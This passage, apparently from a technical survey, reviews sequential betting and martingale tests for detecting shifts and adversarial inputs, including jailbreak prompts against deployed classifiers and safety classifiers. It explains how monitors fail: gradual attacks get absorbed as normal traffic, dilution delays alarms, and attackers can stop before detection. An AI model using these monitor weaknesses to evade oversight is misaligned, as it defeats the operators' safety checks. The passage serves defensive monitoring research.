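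They also tested streams that mixed unaltered and artificially brightened CIFAR-10 images. When the brightening was slight and more than half the images were unaltered, an ordinary conformal martingale soon raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm in that case, or when 60 per cent of the images were brightened more strongly. It did raise one when 70 per cent were severely brightened.

This tolerance is useful for harmless changes but risky against an attacker, because an attack that starts gradually might trigger the adaptation and then count as ordinary traffic. WATCH's second martingale also requires the true labels, which a service classifying users' images seldom has. The first martingale requires only the inputs, but it reacts to harmless shifts, as a batch test does.

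### Tests on adversarial inputs

The main experiments on WATCH and the 2021 kernel test did not include adversarial examples, but some related detectors were built to detect attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) scores an input by how poorly a neural network reconstructs it, and combines p-values in a martingale because relying on a single p-value would make the detector too sensitive.

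More recent work concerns language models. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tests adversarial robustness on a single classifier with 49 attacks, too few to measure detection rates precisely. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) treats one prompt as a stream of words and word fragments, and adds up how unpredictable they are to find where an adversarial ending begins. The method's threshold is chosen to classify training prompts well, so it has no guarantee like the one from Ville's inequality. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) monitors a stream of attacks for a new source, which is a different task from detecting attacks in clean traffic.

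*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) allows the attacker to adapt during deployment. Its test bets on how often unsafe events occur and raises an alarm when the betting wealth reaches 1/α. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if events are dependent, as long as the probability of the next unsafe event never exceeds a known limit when there is no attack. But the system has to recognise unsafe events when they happen, and a misclassified image may give no sign that anything is wrong.

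For tests that monitor inputs, dependence in clean traffic may be a bigger practical problem than the choice of bet. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* warns that long conversations and traffic spikes violate exchangeability. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that overlapping data and a model that keeps adapting can strengthen the dependence between successive scores. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), restarting detectors raised an alarm in all 135 runs on p-values from real forecasting systems, at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee.

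### Inputs answered before the alarm

A betting test can't confirm that traffic is clean. Low wealth means only that there is little evidence of a shift so far, so an operator who held back every input until the test gave a result might wait forever. The service therefore has to answer inputs while evidence accumulates, and an alarm comes too late to stop the adversarial inputs it has already answered. Grosse and colleagues recognised the same limitation in batch tests, which can't reveal an attack until they have enough adversarial inputs. They noted that this could be unacceptable where security is critical.

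Dilution increases the number of adversarial inputs answered before the alarm. This number grows with 1/η, since the delay grows with 1/η². In the one-score model, even with the best possible bet, it is about 41 when adversarial inputs make up 10 per cent of the stream and 360 when they make up 1 per cent. These figures assume that the attack begins when the test does. With restarts and γ = 20,000, the 10 per cent figure rises to about 136. An attacker who needs only a few successes can stop long before the alarm.

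The alarm can still protect later users and start a review of earlier traffic. The restart that has gained the most wealth roughly indicates when the attack began, and so how far back to look.

An operator can also respond before the alarm, because Ville's inequality holds at every level. A clean stream has at most a 20 per cent chance of ever reaching a wealth of 5, so the operator could start slowing suspicious sources at that point. With a 10 per cent adversarial share and the best possible bet, this would happen after about 22 adversarial inputs instead of 41. The early response should be mild, since it will often affect clean traffic. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, the harm came from the system's response to the alarms.
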